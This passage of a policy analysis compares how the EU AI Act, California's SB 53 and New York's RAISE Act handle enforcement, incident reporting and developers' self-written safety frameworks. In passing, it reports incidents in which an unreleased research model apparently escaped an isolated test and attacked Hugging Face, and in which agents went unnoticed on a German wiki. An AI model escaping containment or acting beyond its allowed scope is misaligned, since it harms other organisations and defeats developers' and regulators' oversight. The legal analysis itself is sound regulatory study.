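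The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, a phrase the Act uses for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory. Although the Hugging Face breach happened in the real world, the test behind it is hard to describe as such a trial because it was supposed to stay inside an isolated environment.

The Commission has given the lawyers two slightly different answers. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes it as saying that the duty to reduce a model's systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission wouldn't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as he thought had happened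 with Hugging Face.

The narrower position has a practical flaw. If the duties begin only when the model escapes, the developer has no duty to prevent the escape, and there may be nothing to punish except a late report.

The Act's text supports the broader position better than its critics allow. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and development happens mostly before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as a single model. If OpenAI's research model came from the same training run as a product already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market. If it came from a new run, that argument fails, and the case would depend on whether a company can have duties for a model it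 has never sold. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, says there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market.

According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that the Commission will argue for something like the broader view.

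The companies' second possible defence is that fines would be retroactive, because the incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose them on 2 August 2026. The Commission would probably answer that the duties already applied, and that an inadequate risk assessment remains a breach every day until somebody corrects it. A report that OpenAI should have filed in the spring and still hadn't filed in September would be the clearest example of a continuing breach.

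Even if the Commission wins on both points, its strongest power, withdrawing a model from the European market, would not affect a model that was never on that market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can always say it has shut one model down and is using another, and that regulators should focus on preventing the next incident. He suggests they specify what they might require, such as keeping a model off the internet until its developer has fixed a safety problem.

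If the courts decide that unreleased models are outside the Act, the Office will have to rely on its relationships with developers to oversee them. Developers that want the Office to look favourably on their next product might still call it about a failed test. But they would know that the Office had no formal power to fall back on for these models, which may be the most dangerous.

Incident reporting also has gaps. The Act defines a serious incident largely by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody has shown that the agents on the German wiki did measurable harm, so it isn't obvious that any reporting deadline applied, even though regulators want to be warned when a model does something nobody intended. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but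 that future incidents may not be. Companies also can't report incidents they haven't noticed, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office had noticed the agents on the wiki.

### Companies that skipped the talks

The other August letters went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. Mondaq reports that more than 30 companies received these letters, while Regnier gave that figure for both kinds of August request combined. According to Borak, the companies are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

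The letters are a good use of the AI Office's small staff, because a missing summary is easy to spot and a letter takes little work to send. Providers can also see from the choice of recipients that joining the talks will keep them out of the first round of letters, which gives them a reason to take part.

The drawback is unequal treatment. A company that had joined the talks got no letter, even if it hadn't published its summary and was apparently in breach of the same duty. That is defensible for a few months. If it goes on for years, companies will learn that they can attend meetings instead of publishing the summary, and copyright holders, who want to know whether their work is in the training data, will get nothing from the meetings.

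Some outsiders wanted the Office to go further from the start. According to Soares, SaferAI and other groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers with confidence, arguing that the rules would lose credibility if officials never imposed penalties when a case called for them. SaferAI's policy lead, Chloé Touzet, wanted officials to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. She suggested starting with cyber risks, and warned against ignoring biological risks just because nothing visible had gone wrong yet.

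She expects the first three to six months to set the tone. A formal case opened in December or January would fall within that period, but a fine would not. Enforcement of the EU's law on online platforms gives an idea of the likely pace. The law's duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, the Commission opened a case against X that December, and it fined the company in December 2025. If a case against OpenAI or Anthropic took as long, the fine would come around the end of 2028, when the models involved would be several generations old.

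The Commission still has a reasonable case for patience. Its first fine under the AI Act will almost certainly end up in court, and a badly chosen case could produce a ruling that the Act doesn't cover unreleased models. Fining a company that failed to publish its training summary would be much safer than fining a developer whose research model escaped. But if that company were small, the fine would put little pressure on OpenAI.

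### California's self-written rules

SB 53 combines a fixed rule with self-regulation. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework. The law lists what the framework has to cover, such as how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it responds and how it protects the model's weights, but the company sets the content. If the company breaks its published framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

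The company can change its framework at any time, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change, so this duty works only through reputation. Journalists and watchdog groups can read the reasons and object, but the company can ignore their objections. The rule does stop developers from quietly weakening their frameworks, as some had done with their voluntary policies.

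A developer can also limit which of its commitments become binding. Anthropic publishes a separate framework for California and keeps its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. SB 53 probably doesn't let the attorney general enforce promises that appear only in the voluntary document, so a company can advertise an ambitious policy while being legally bound by a less ambitious one.

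California's officials have few powers that would support relational enforcement. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and regular summaries of how developers assess catastrophic risks from the models they use in-house. The summaries could be valuable because they cover unreleased models that the AI Act may not reach. But the office can't demand further documents, test a model or delay a release. If a summary worried its staff, they could ask the company questions, but the company could decline to answer.

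The law's first public controversy came six weeks after it took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore the law, by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model whose missing safeguards the group had criticised in its review of voluntary commitments. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, and that the company had tried to clarify the ambiguous wording in the model's safety report.

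The dispute shows that developers who write their own rules have a reason to write them vaguely, as well as to promise less. In a contract case, courts often read an unclear clause against the party that wrote it, which would help the attorney general. But courts tend to give a defendant the benefit of the doubt when the state is seeking a penalty, which would help OpenAI. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about compliance, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company with a vague framework can nearly always claim that it read its own words reasonably.

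It is also unclear whether OpenAI's clarification changed the framework. It had no legal effect if it only explained what the company had always meant, but if it narrowed the duty, it was arguably a material change, and OpenAI would have had to publish a revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

The attorney general could settle these questions in court, but he doesn't appear to have sued anybody under SB 53 so far. He may be investigating quietly, or may have decided that the allegation was weak. A case worth $1 million, or $2 million if he could prove two violations, also may not justify the lawyers needed to fight OpenAI over the meaning of one sentence.

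The summer's incidents showed how narrow the reporting duty is. It covers little besides actual harm and deception by a model, and deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach, for example, injured nobody. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) in September that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far would not cover the summer's events. He wants legislators to widen them, because the disclosure framework OpenAI has promised to write would be voluntary.

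### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) ended up close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter and would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it, and the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

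The final law drops the ban on risky releases. Like SB 53, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are still far too small to deter a company that could gain €200 million from a breach.

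New York's RAISE Act adds an office for frontier developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and allows the office to issue regulations. The office can fill gaps it finds without waiting for the legislature, as long as it stays within the law's terms. The department also has experience managing long relationships with rich, complicated companies. But bank examiners can inspect a bank's books at any time, and the RAISE Act gives the new office much less access, so most of its work will be reading what developers send.

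The 72-hour deadline may help the relationship between the company and the regulator. A company usually doesn't yet understand what went wrong by then, so its first report has to start a conversation, whereas 15 days would give its lawyers time to polish the account. But the 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, and a cautious company can be slow to make that determination.

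Federal preemption could still freeze or override state AI laws, so developers have some reason not to invest much yet in a relationship with New York's new office.

### The three records compared

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| **Who writes the detailed terms** | Experts, in the Code of Practice, unless the company proposes its own way to comply | The developer | The developer, with possible state regulations |
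| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | "Without undue delay", or five days for cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| **Who receives reports** | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services |
| **Who can seek or impose penalties** | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general |
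| **Can officials test or restrict a model?** | Yes | No | No |
| **Formal steps so far** | Requests for information | None known | None possible yet |

The European record is the most informative about dialogue, and it is mixed. A year of talks was enough to get OpenAI and Anthropic to phone Brussels when something went badly wrong, even before the Commission had any power to fine them. But the talks did not get the AI Office the documents it needed, and they did not prevent the incidents, all of which the two companies disclosed after months of discussing systemic risk with officials. Similar incidents happened at Meta, which never signed the Code, and at the Chinese developer Moonshot, so the cause was probably a mistake common across the industry. The talks may still have prevented other incidents, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

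The Commission has so far used its formal powers to send letters, to which developers have apparently replied. It hasn't yet fined any model provider. If the replies contain facts that the voluntary documents left out, that would be good evidence that developers tell a regulator more when they face a fine. The Commission hasn't published anything about the replies, so a decision to open proceedings may give the first indication of what they contain.

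California offers almost no evidence about dialogue, because its law gives officials so little to discuss with companies. Its record mainly shows what happens when a regulator's only tool is a fixed penalty. A watchdog group made a specific allegation, the company disputed the wording, and ten months later the public still doesn't know whether the state thinks the law was broken. In Europe, officials with the same doubts about a company's conduct could ask for more documents, as the AI Office did with the two developers in October.

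The laws also failed in similar places. In the Hugging Face breach, an unreleased model attacked another company, and no one was killed or injured. SB 53 didn't require a report because no one was hurt, and the AI Act may turn out not to apply because the model was unreleased. New York's law will probably have California's problem, since its final terms follow SB 53 closely. Lawmakers in all three places wrote their definitions around harm done by products, but the first serious incidents came from tests. The Commission is trying to extend the AI Act's broad duties to cover tests, but SB 53 has no comparable duty that California's attorney general could extend.

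No court has ruled on any of these laws, so the size of a realistic fine and *p*, the probability that a fine survives an appeal, are both guesses. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services is due to publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. If a summary lists no incidents, the summary alone won't show whether nothing serious happened, the definition of an incident was too narrow or companies failed to report them.
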